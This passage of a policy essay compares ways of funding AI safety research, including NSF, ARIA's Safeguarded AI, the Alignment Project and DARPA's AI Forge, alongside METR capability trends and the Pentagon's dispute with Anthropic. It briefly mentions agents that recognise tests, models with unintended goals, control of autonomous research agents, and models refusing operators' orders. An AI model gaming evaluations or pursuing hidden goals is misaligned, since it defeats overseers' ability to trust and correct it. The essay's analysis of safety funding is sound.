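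He argues that much of NSF's independence rested on custom, and that presidents and legislators of both parties had interfered with it. Under pressure from Senator Joseph McCarthy, the young foundation refused to support any "avowed communist", a policy other agencies copied. In 2025 NSF cancelled grants at Harvard and suspended others at the University of California, Los Angeles, until courts intervened. On this view, new safeguards for the existing agency would fail as the board did.

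Ramzanali's proposal revives the dispute over the bill that Truman vetoed in 1947. Like that bill, it would put private citizens in charge of public money, and the nonprofit's board could include professors whose universities received some of it. The plan partly answers Truman's objection, since the president would keep full control of the other agency and could use it for urgent national problems. Voters would still have less say over the research the nonprofit chose, and a defender of the plan has to accept that in order to protect the research.

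The nonprofit's independence would depend in practice on how it was funded. NSF's board failed in 2026 partly because others controlled the spending. A nonprofit that waited each year for the White House to release its funds would have the same weakness, even if its board members were secure in their posts. An endowment of the kind that Isaiah Bowman's committee wanted in 1945 would avoid this.

A separate budget would at least stop NSF's leaders from moving money out of basic research after Congress had approved it. It would not protect basic research from Congress, but in recent years Congress has been the more reliable supporter. In January 2026 it rejected the administration's proposal to cut NSF by 57 per cent. Ramzanali expects Congress to debate the agency's legal authority again in 2027.

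### The 2027 budget

The administration has since proposed another deep cut. Its request for fiscal 2027 would reduce NSF's budget by 55 per cent and close the social sciences directorate, according to AERA's *President Trump Dismisses Members of the National Science Board* (2026). Widder calculates that it would also cut TIP, the directorate that has grown most, by 43 per cent. The share of proposals that NSF funds would fall from 19 per cent to 7 per cent.

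Congress has not accepted this request either, but its two houses disagree. House appropriators backed a 20 per cent cut. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators published a draft on 12 November with a modest increase. NSF's 2026 appropriation is $8.75 billion. The White House would give it about $3.9 billion, the House about $7 billion and the Senate slightly more than it has now.

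Legislators are also negotiating over how tightly to restrict the agency, after it exceeded the 5 per cent limit in 2026. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, warns that without stronger language the administration could again delay or redirect the money. A temporary law funds NSF until 11 December 2026.

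## How governments have funded AI safety research, 2023–2026

AI safety research includes several kinds of work. Interpretability researchers look inside an AI model to find out why it gives the answers it does. Alignment researchers try to get a system to pursue what people intend, and control researchers try to limit the damage it could do if alignment fails. Robustness researchers try to keep systems working properly when somebody attacks or tricks them. Evaluators test what models can do and how they behave, and some mathematicians try to prove that a system will stay within stated limits. Much of this is use-inspired basic research, because nobody yet understands frontier models (the most capable of their time) well enough to treat their safety as ordinary engineering. The mathematicians need little equipment, but the evaluators need access to models that a few companies own.

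Since 2023 the American, British and Canadian governments have funded AI safety research through four main programmes. The NSF programme was the closest to a traditional basic-science grant. The British programmes gave government staff more say in choosing the research. In AI Forge, the newest American programme, a defence agency supplies the problems and university researchers supply the methods.

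### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In 2023 NSF opened a programme with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, to fund research on the safety of systems that use machine learning, such as self-driving cars. They planned to spend $20 million over two budget years. Researchers proposed their own projects, and outside scientists reviewed them. Winners could receive up to $1.5 million over several years and were free to publish. NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards in late 2023.

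One unusual condition excluded proposals that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary task. More accurate vision would probably make a self-driving car safer, for example, but car makers already have good reason to pay for that. The rule reserved the money for work that companies were less likely to fund.

The programme was a competition with a fixed budget, not a permanent part of NSF, so only the individual grants continued after it ended. Their recipients publish separate papers on separate problems, and NSF has no AI system of its own on which to test the results. That makes it hard to say what the $20 million achieved, though the same is true of most NSF grants.

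### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The British government set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023, partly in imitation of DARPA. Its programme directors design their own programmes and choose the teams. David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, wanted people to demand a proof before they trusted an AI system with anything important. His method has roughly four steps:

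1. People write a "world model", a mathematical description of whatever the AI would control, such as a power grid, including what is uncertain about it.
2. They write a specification of what must not happen. It might set a limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. An AI system designs a controller for the grid, together with a certificate, which is a proof that the controller meets the specification in the modelled world.
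4. A simple program checks the certificate. People then have to trust the checker, the specification and the model, but not the AI that designed the controller.

The weak point is the world model, because a proof gives no protection against events the model leaves out. The programme addresses this with deliberately conservative models, which cover everything the real system might do and some things it would not. This makes a proof more trustworthy but harder to find, since the controller must also be safe in situations that will never occur.

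ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million, or roughly $80 million. Some of it went to mathematicians and computer scientists, mostly at universities, to develop languages for writing the models, specifications and certificates. ARIA wanted them to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. This was basic research, but the rest of the programme needed the definition.

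Safeguarded AI has since changed direction. The original plan covered mathematical tools, machine learning that would use them, and practical applications. ARIA now lists only the tools and applications. The programme's stated aim is to use "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical systems, both software and the physical equipment it runs, and its latest open call is for cybersecurity work. ARIA marks at least seven of the theory projects as closed and at least eleven as active, though some of the closed ones may have finished on schedule.

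The first plan treated AI mainly as the thing to be checked, whereas in the present plan AI does much of the checking. General-purpose models have become good at writing proofs that a computer can verify, which probably made training a separate system to do this less useful. The new aim is also easier to test, because a team can check whether the method finds flaws in real software. Verified software would make a water company harder to attack, even for an attacker who uses AI, but it would not make any AI model behave as its developers intend.

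A programme director can make a change like this mid-programme, whereas NSF's grantees could keep working on their original question for the length of the grant, whatever happened in AI.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the fund grew to about £27 million. The institute published a list of open problems and invited researchers in many fields to apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million to work on them.

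This arrangement resembles ONR's in the 1940s. A government office with its own technical staff decides which problems matter, and outside researchers decide how to approach them. The institute also does alignment research, so it has people who can recognise a useful result. Unlike ONR, it takes money from companies whose products the researchers study. A shared fund weakens any one company's influence, but the companies still have a common interest in which questions researchers ask.

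Canada has made some of the smaller awards. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects chosen by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs the research programme of Canada's safety institute. Each project receives $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars, along with computing time and expert advice, with a second year possible. The four awards total $660,000 for one year and would total $1.32 million for two, so the $1 million cannot fund all four for a full second year.

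One of the four, led by the statistician Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is about failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in a million conversations. A tester who tries 100,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If a hundred million people use the model once a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use.

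The other three projects use game theory to limit what groups of AI agents can do, test whether further training can reliably correct a model's bad behaviour, and use simulated physics data to study how models learn. The last is close to basic research in Bush's sense. A safety programme included it because somebody there thought a better theory of learning would eventually help, but a year may be too short to find out whether it does.

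### How AI Forge chose its problems

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026, with the AI centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a close partner. The White House had called for such a programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. DARPA runs it from the Information Processing Techniques Office, which shares its name with the office that built up the first university AI laboratories in the 1960s. NSF's technology directorate handles that agency's part.

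The programme's list of research problems, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), argues that national security needs AI that people can rely on when lives are at stake, and that companies neglect some of the necessary research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. The argument is more convincing for some problems than for others. Few private customers need an AI agent that can work with documents at several levels of secrecy without mixing them. But any business that gives an agent access to its computers wants one that outsiders cannot manipulate, so AI companies already have strong reasons to work on that problem.

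DARPA, NSF and the NIST centre drew up the first 15 challenges after a workshop in January 2026. The participants were eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. DARPA lists no universities among the participants, although universities would do the research. ONR had started from the Navy's needs too, but its staff then asked scientists what research most needed doing.

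Five challenges concerned interpretability, five concerned control and five concerned robustness against attack. Broadly, the agencies want an AI system's operators to understand why it acted as it did, and to be able to stop or correct it and depend on it when an enemy is trying to subvert it. Most AI safety researchers would recognise these as their own subjects. Some of the challenges also rest on the assumption, shared by many of those researchers, that an AI agent may have picked up goals its developers did not intend.

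DARPA's military purpose is clearest where safety and usefulness conflict. Most AI models stop learning once their developers release them. A model that kept learning in the field could adapt to a new threat, but an enemy could gradually corrupt it by feeding it false data. DARPA holds that the operational benefits "outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A science agency might first have asked whether anyone should use them, but DARPA, as a mission agency, had decided that before the research began. A university team could still find that the systems cannot be made secure enough.

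DARPA hypothesizes that the programme's research will lead companies and agencies to adopt AI faster. Faster adoption is a reasonable goal for a customer that cannot use a system it doesn't trust, but it is not quite the same as preventing harm, since a safety study may rightly conclude that nobody should deploy the system. DARPA does want the programme to produce evidence that officials can use when deciding whether to approve a system, and that evidence, if reported honestly, would sometimes lead them to refuse.

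### Revising the list every six months

DARPA promised to revisit the challenges every six months because AI changes so quickly. The second list has nine challenges in four areas. It appears in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website.

The fourth area is assurance, or how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Much of it was moved from other areas. Checking scientific results from an AI that knows more than human experts used to come under interpretability, and predicting how a system will perform on a mission came under control. A more substantial change is a separate challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves, which the first list mentioned mainly as one use for secure containment. Systems that learn continuously no longer have their own challenge.

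Projects last a year, so agencies revising the list every six months could change it twice before a team finished. A team rejected in one round may submit an improved proposal later, but only if it fits the new list. Broad challenges would reduce this problem, and the challenges on a list of nine are probably broader than those on a list of 15. ONR avoided this problem by choosing whole fields, such as electronics, that remained useful to the Navy for decades.

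### How universities compete for the money

DARPA first asked universities to describe what they could do. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), allowed one response per university, which a senior administrator had to approve. It asked about previous work on the three areas, links with defence companies, and whether the university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of winning it. Nearly 130 universities replied. DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, presents this as proof of urgent national demand, but it is weak evidence, since a university loses very little by telling a possible funder that it is interested.

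A nonprofit called Riverside Research administers the forum through which the money flows. It was once a military electronics laboratory at Columbia University and became independent in 1967. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the competition works like this:

1. A university joins the forum, and Riverside Research sends members a call for proposals.
2. A team submits an abstract of up to five pages on one of the challenges.
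3. The programme's Governing Council chooses some of the teams for a "Pitch Day", where they present their plans.
4. The council makes the final selection, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university.
5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

In June DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The forum capped first-round awards at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. That is a large sum for one year in most university computer science departments, but it is hard to spend well because a doctoral student takes about five years to train and a good postdoctoral researcher may not move for a one-year job. The terms suit an existing group that can assign its current members to a new problem.

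Each university may submit only one abstract per round, and if it sends more, the forum evaluates only the first valid one. A university with twenty relevant research groups must therefore choose among them before any expert in Washington sees their ideas. The rule gives smaller universities better odds than an open competition would, an outcome Harley Kilgore would have supported. It also shifts part of the selection to university administrators, who may favour a well-known professor over an unusual idea. Researchers can partly avoid the limit by joining any number of teams led by other universities.

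The lead researcher and any co-leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents. NSF's ordinary grants have no such requirement. Other foreigners may take part, but each needs approval before Pitch Day, and even permanent residents must submit the forms. These rules will exclude some able people and discourage others in a field that depends heavily on foreign students. The agencies presumably adopted them for security, although the work is unclassified.

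The rules on openness are closer to NSF's than to a weapons programme's. All projects must be fundamental research, the government's term for unclassified work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. According to GovSignals, teams should also release what they produce under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and adapt it. Kilgore had wanted public access to publicly funded inventions, and here a defence agency makes it a condition of entry. The licences should also make it easier for AI companies to adopt a useful method, because they would not have to buy the rights.

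### Access to companies' models and computing

The most distinctive promise of AI Forge is access to frontier models and to more computing power than universities can afford. Matthew Marge, the DARPA programme manager in charge, argues in DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that some research needs both the scale of companies and the depth of universities. His argument is strongest for problems that appear only in the most capable models, since a professor who studies a small model cannot be sure that the findings apply to a large one.

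According to GovSignals, teams in the first round get this access through the cloud. They estimate how much computing time or model use they will need. These costs have no fixed ceiling and do not count towards the $1.5 million, so a project that uses a lot of computing could receive support worth far more than its budget.

Cloud access is enough for some of the challenges but perhaps not for others. Researchers can learn whether an AI agent goes wrong after hours of work by watching what it does. To learn which internal mechanism caused the mistake, they have to look inside the model, which companies' ordinary cloud services do not allow. They can examine models whose developers have published them in full, but these are usually less capable than the best private ones. For interpretability, then, the value of the promise depends on whether companies give researchers more access than any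 paying customer gets.

The companies have some reason to help. DARPA tells them that the programme will raise their credibility with the security agencies, let them use the talents of university researchers, and allow them to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Companies know their models better than outsiders do, so a test they helped to design is more likely to work, but they also have an interest in tests that their models pass. Truman objected in 1947 to a science board whose members' universities could receive its grants. AI Forge presents a similar conflict of interest, because companies have helped to choose the research that may determine how the government judges their products.

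### What AI Forge had done by late 2026

The forum has completed its first call for proposals, and universities can still join for later rounds (GovSignals, *AI Forge*). In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Its list of participants included universities and 13 government sponsors, 11 of them defence or intelligence bodies, but no AI companies.

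By October the website listed the revised challenges and gave the 23rd as the date for publishing the next round's schedule. It also called the NIST centre by its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order in September had required agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the new name does not mean that the centre now works only on machines more capable than humans.

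Projects last 12 months and none was active in late August, so the first results are unlikely before the autumn of 2027. Until then the programme can be judged only on its design. Some safety researchers already like it. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that included Marge's launch letter, called the project "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use. The programme has an advantage over NSF's earlier grants in this respect, since the agencies that chose the problems are also supposed to use the answers.

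Competition for the awards may be severe. If half of the 129 institutions applied and the council made six awards, about one applicant in eleven would succeed. By comparison, ONR funded roughly one in three of the proposals it thought worthwhile.

### The four programmes compared

| Question | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problems? | Researchers, within a theme set by NSF | The programme director | The UK institute publishes an agenda, and researchers propose projects within it | Government agencies, after a workshop with AI companies; they revise the list every six months |
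| Who picks the projects? | NSF programme officers, after peer review | The programme director | The institute and its partners | A Governing Council, after teams present their plans |
| On what terms, and for how long? | Grants of up to $1.5 million for several years | Funding for teams that contribute to a common aim, which ARIA has changed | £50,000 to £1 million; in Canada $165,000 for one year, perhaps two | Subcontracts of up to $1.5 million for 12 months, with computing on top |
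| To whom does the agency answer? | The President and Congress | Its own board and the UK science ministry | The UK science ministry; CIFAR runs the Canadian part | DARPA to the Pentagon; NSF and NIST's centre to the President by separate routes |
| May researchers publish? | Yes | Yes, in the theory work | Yes | Yes, with open-source licences |
| Will the funder use the results? | No | Partly, in later stages of the programme | Yes, in its own research and testing | Defence and intelligence agencies intend to |

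Of the four programmes, only the NSF's fits one of the two postwar models in almost every respect. AI Forge is a mission programme in its choice of problems and its intended users, but its publication rules come from the basic-science tradition. The programmes probably differ most in how much time they give researchers. An NSF grantee had several years to work on one question, while an AI Forge team has to show results after one year.

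### Public programmes and one philanthropic grant

These programmes are small compared with the largest private gifts. One philanthropic grant to Resolution, an AI safety organisation, is worth $160 million. That is about twice the budget of Safeguarded AI and enough to fund more than 100 AI Forge projects at the first round's limit per project.

It is probably more than all four programmes combined. Safeguarded AI has roughly $80 million, the Alignment Project has about $36 million, and the NSF programme had $20 million. AI Forge's first year would add $9 million if it made six awards of the maximum size. The total is about $145 million, spread over several years and three countries' budgets, and some of it came from companies and philanthropists. This sum excludes computing and the governments' own safety staff, so it understates public spending on AI safety, but it is a better measure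 of what outside researchers could apply for.

The comparison also depends on how long Resolution takes to spend the money. Over four years it would have $40 million a year, enough to employ a large permanent staff, which no university team can do with a one-year subcontract. But a donor who gives $160 million to one organisation relies on one group's judgement about what to study. The same sum in grants could support a hundred groups that disagree with each other.

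Governments could afford much more than they have spent. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's investment in AI at over $700 million a year, more than four times the Resolution grant. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems cost about $10 million a year, including the philanthropists' share, which is less than 1.5 per cent of NSF's AI investment. NSF also funds relevant work under other names, such as computer security and machine learning theory, so safety's true share is higher.

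## Which funding model suits AI safety research

Few people have argued by name for either postwar model in AI safety. DARPA comes closest to a full argument for mission funding in its list of problems for AI Forge. Nobody seems to have published a full case for the basic-science model. When NSF announced its first safety grants in 2023, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the agency considered safety paramount to the growth of AI. That supports funding the research but doesn't explain why the money should go through grants. The case for the basic-science model has to come mostly from the postwar dispute, and applying that dispute to AI is an inference. No study has compared the two models on AI safety research.

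### The case for basic-science grants

The best reason to let researchers choose the problems is that nobody knows which problems matter most. Engineers building radar in 1942 knew what a good set would do, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. DARPA itself argues that today's standard tests do not credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in real use, partly because a capable agent can learn to recognise a test. When tests are this unreliable, any official list of problems will probably contain mistakes.

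Uncertainty about the questions is a reason to fund many approaches, but peer review does not guarantee variety, because reviewers in a small field may share assumptions. Project Hindsight found that many of the important scientific contributions to weapons came from people whose peers disagreed with them and who had to find money elsewhere. This supports leaving room for unpopular ideas, but it does not show that a panel of scientists would leave more room than a good programme manager.

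Independence from the funder matters more in safety research than in most fields, because an honest study may conclude that nobody should use a product. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors, which may well be true, but readers cannot check the conclusions. They know about the redactions only because METR had secured the right to disclose them.

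Company grants raise a milder form of the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes grants of more than $5 million to 11 projects from a fund run by an association of AI companies. The UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* describes a company paying for a doctoral student's work at a public university. Neither arrangement necessarily biases the results, but researchers whose careers depended on such money would have a reason not to embarrass the donors.

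NSF is a weaker example of independence than it used to be. It lists American leadership and economic competitiveness among the aims of its AI investments, and it has terminated or frozen grants on ideological grounds. A professor whose results annoyed the administration could not count on the agency's protection. A fixed term and a budget that officials cannot withdraw protect such a professor, and a mission agency could offer both.

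Grants also train students, and the field is short of people. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical safety funding, and that the staff had been surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to fund. Larger awards to existing teams would not fix that, but training doctoral students might. Training would take too long if the next two years are decisive, but students also do a lot of research while they train. ONR's physical science projects in 1948 involved more graduate students than senior investigators, so a mission agency can train people too if its contracts last long enough.

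The argument from openness distinguishes the two models even less, since AI Forge requires its teams to do publishable research. Some safety work also loses its value once it is public. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a government service that grades models on exclusive data, which presumably have to stay private because a company could otherwise train its model on the answers. Secrecy about defences is harder to justify. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as ad hoc. Hiding a defence may slow an attacker, but it also keeps outside researchers from discovering that the defence does not work.

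### The case for mission funding

Many people in AI safety think there is very little time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as showing that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems could be improving themselves without human help in less than a year, though the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could intervene. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* made a more moderate version of the argument, noting that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade.

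If they are right, AI safety may be a crisis of the kind for which Gross and Sampat recommend copying OSRD. But OSRD mostly exploited what scientists already knew. Gross and Sampat quote James Conant's view that the main difficulty in wartime was organisational, because somebody had to link researchers quickly to the manufacturers who would make the weapons and the troops who would use them. Some safety work faces a similar difficulty. A program that monitors AI agents may succeed in a laboratory and still need a great deal of engineering before a government department can install it. But interpretability is still an unsolved scientific problem, because nobody can yet reliably read a large model's reasons for acting. A short deadline is a good argument for mission funding of methods that nearly work, but it does not make research on unsolved problems easier to plan.

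Mission agencies also promise access to frontier models and computing, much as they once paid for machines that ordinary grants could not buy. NSF could buy the same cloud computing that DARPA's AI Forge program offers, but permission to look inside a company's private model is scarcer. Under AI Forge, DARPA gives companies reasons to cooperate but cannot force them to. It has more to bargain with than NSF because the companies want to sell to the armed forces.

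A more convincing argument is that somebody should look for work that nobody is doing, because a review panel cannot fund a proposal that no one has written. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell 2026) describes grantmakers who look for gaps and recruit people to start new organisations, as well as judging applications. ONR's staff worked in a similar way when they toured universities and asked scientists what most needed doing.

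The weakness of this arrangement is that it relies on a few people's judgement. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An approach that most of them dismissed would struggle to survive. ARPA's AI laboratories had a related problem in the 1970s, when a new director with different priorities took over the agency. There is also little evidence that programme managers choose better projects than reviewers. Managers' ability to find gaps is a good reason to give them some of the money, but not all of it.

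Finally, somebody has to use the results. NSF can publish a method for detecting deception in a model and never learn whether anyone tried it. The agencies behind AI Forge could test the method on their own systems and require it in the next contract. However, the most important users are the companies that build and run frontier models, and a defence agency has influence mainly over what it buys. Having potential users inside an organisation doesn't guarantee that they will accept the help either. A submarine officer turned the Bird Dogs away.

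### What changes during a three-year grant

METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend holds,

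doublings during a project = length in months ÷ 3.6.

The horizon therefore doubles ten times during a three-year grant, growing by a factor of about 1,000. The best model can do a task that takes a person 27 hours when the grant begins, and one that takes about 14 working years when it ends.

The wait for a decision also matters. Granted AI, a company that sells software for grant applicants, says that NSF takes 6 to 12 months from submission to award, and that DARPA aims to start its AI Exploration awards, which pay for quick feasibility tests, within three months of an announcement. These are not official figures. GovSignals lists the steps from abstract to award for AI Forge but gives no dates for them. DARPA published the first problems on 1 June 2026, and Granted AI gives 24 August as the deadline for proposals.

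| Funding | Time before work starts | Doublings | Length of project | Doublings |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Three-year NSF grant | 6–12 months from submission | 1.7–3.3 | 36 months | 10 |
| DARPA AI Exploration | Up to 3 months from announcement | Up to 0.8 | 18 months | 5 |
| AI Forge | 12 weeks from announcement to deadline, then an unstated time | At least 0.8 | 12 months | 3.3 |

The longest wait for a decision at NSF is as long as a whole AI Forge project. NSF could shorten it without changing who chooses the research, so slow decisions are a reason to reform grants more than to abandon them. AI Forge also has delays, because it opens a new call only about every six months. If someone has an idea just after a deadline, no one in the programme reads it for 1.7 doublings.

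The figure of ten doublings is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, which would mean between nine and eleven doublings in three years. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The number of doublings depends more on the period one extrapolates from. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a three-year grant spans only about five doublings, and the horizon grows 35-fold.

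The doublings are not all equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the difficulty seems to rise more evenly with each doubling, as far as his data extend.

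METR's tasks may also overstate the models' abilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed that size, performance on real work would lag the tests by about a year and a half, and a grant would still span as many doublings. But Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would mean that practical abilities are growing more slowly than the trend implies.

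Whichever rate is right, how much value a grant loses with each doubling depends on the research it funds. Research goes stale when its conclusions depend on the particular models it studied, and fixed tests are the clearest case. METR added longer tasks to its collection in January 2026. By early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models did too well on it for METR to tell them apart. METR estimated one new model's horizon at 12 hours, but anything from 5 to 66 was plausible. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too low. Her January guess has still held up better than the test. METR's November figure, which comes from a different set of tasks, is 27 hours.

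A measured failure rate goes out of date quickly, and so does a patch against one kind of attack. Experimental findings about why models behave as they do can last longer, but only if someone repeats the experiments on newer models. A correct theorem stays true, though systems may stop resembling the ones it describes. Similarly, a statistical method such as Bei Jiang's for estimating rare failures could remain useful after every estimate made with it is out of date.

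Another risk of funding theory is that AI may soon do the same work for much less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A funder who pays a mathematician for three years to prove a particular theorem may therefore be overpaying. It seems better to pay for three years spent working out what safety should mean and which theorem would help. Models may get better at judgement too, so even a long grant should let its holder move money from salaries to computing.

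### What the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows about patrons

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's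 speech.

This dispute between a customer and a supplier shows that the Pentagon and a developer can want different things from a safe model, though it does not show that DARPA would punish a professor for an unwelcome result. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and the humans in a military system are its operators. If a model refuses an officer's order because its developer has forbidden that kind of task, the model has failed by DARPA's definition, but the developer may think it worked perfectly.

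The Pentagon has a respectable argument, much like Truman's in 1947, that elected governments should decide how a country defends itself, and that private citizens who disagree should persuade voters instead of building their own limits into the equipment. The department objects to safeguards that restrict the department itself, but it supports safeguards against misuse by others. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wants companies to protect their models against misuse and is concerned that others could turn them into weapons.

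A military patron has good reason to support work on resisting attacks or keeping an agent within its orders, but much less reason to pay for research on when a model should refuse an order or whether a particular military use is too dangerous. If defence money paid for most of the field, researchers could find other subjects easier to fund, even if nobody forbade this research. Forman described this kind of influence in postwar physics.

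Military funding also places conditions on researchers. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a plan to use AI to look for foreign influence among professors with defence funding. Experts warned that the software could misunderstand research partnerships and miss real espionage unless people made the final decisions. A defence agency has good reason to worry about spies, but an innocent researcher with Chinese co-authors may decide the money is not worth the trouble.

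### Several patrons, with an ONR among them

A third position is to have several funders, as Emanuel Piore wanted, and to make one of them an office like the early ONR. Government scientists would choose broad fields relevant to AI safety. Researchers would propose their own problems within those fields, work under loose contracts, and publish the results. The office would belong to a body that tests or uses AI, so that people in the same organization would want the answers. Britain's AI Security Institute already comes close to this with the Alignment Project. In the United States the nearest equivalent would be a research office attached to NIST's AI centre.

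Such an office would avoid the worst faults of the two pure models. Unlike NSF, it would have a user for its results, and it would give researchers more choice than AI Forge does. Having several funders would also let researchers take a proposal that one disliked to another, and a civilian funder could support research on refusing military orders.

Having several funders helps only if they judge proposals separately. AI Forge brings together DARPA, NSF and NIST's centre, but they share one list of problems and one council that picks the winners, so a rejected team has had one review instead of three. Philanthropy adds a different kind of funder, and Hazell expects it to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. But the same few dozen grantmakers would presumably advise a new government office or leave to join it. ONR and the Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because they shared advisers,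 and AI safety is a much smaller field than physics was then.

The most practical objection to adding funders is staffing. Each one needs people who can tell good work from bad, and a weak office would waste money or copy the others. The workload looks manageable. If 60 people directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for about $17 million, or about $33 million if there were only 30. In 1948 the branches of Piore's division handled an average of $2.5 million each, about $35 million at today's prices, although each branch head had a staff. ONR found its branch heads partly by borrowing professors for a year or two. A new office could do the same if it published their conflicts of interest and kept them out of decisions about their own universities.

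The larger doubt is whether ONR's 1946 design can work now that companies hold most of the money and the models. After the war, only the government could pay for physics on the scale physicists had got used to, so Conrad could offer universities something they could not get elsewhere. AI safety researchers can apply to a foundation or work for a company, and many of them most need access that no government office has to give. Even METR, which did get access inside Anthropic, could not publish most of the evidence it thought mattered. A modern ONR would have to spend much of its effort negotiating with companies, or persuade Congress to make them open their models to qualified researchers.

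Getting research findings adopted has also become harder. When ONR learned something useful about electronics, it could tell the Navy's own bureaus, which developed the equipment. A government office that found a better way to train a safe model would have to persuade several competing companies to use it, perhaps again with each new generation of models. Gross and Sampat saw a similar difficulty in applying OSRD's methods to climate change. But an AI safety office started today could borrow contracts and reviewers from existing agencies, whereas Bush and the Bird Dogs had to invent ways of paying universities.

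These differences weaken the case for a large new ONR-style agency that mainly offers money, and strengthen the case for a small one that can get its own and other funders' grantees access to frontier models. A philanthropist can pay a team to study a frontier model, but cannot require a company to give the team access or make a government department act on the team's findings.

### Matching the terms to the work

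AI safety research is too varied for one set of funding terms. The table divides it into three kinds of work and lists suggested terms for each. These suggestions are inferences from the postwar record and from how quickly each kind of result becomes outdated. No government has tested them as a set.

| Question | Theory | Experimental study of models | Tests for government use |
|---|---|---|---|
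| Who chooses the problems? | Researchers | Researchers, within fields that a government office chooses | The agency that needs the test |
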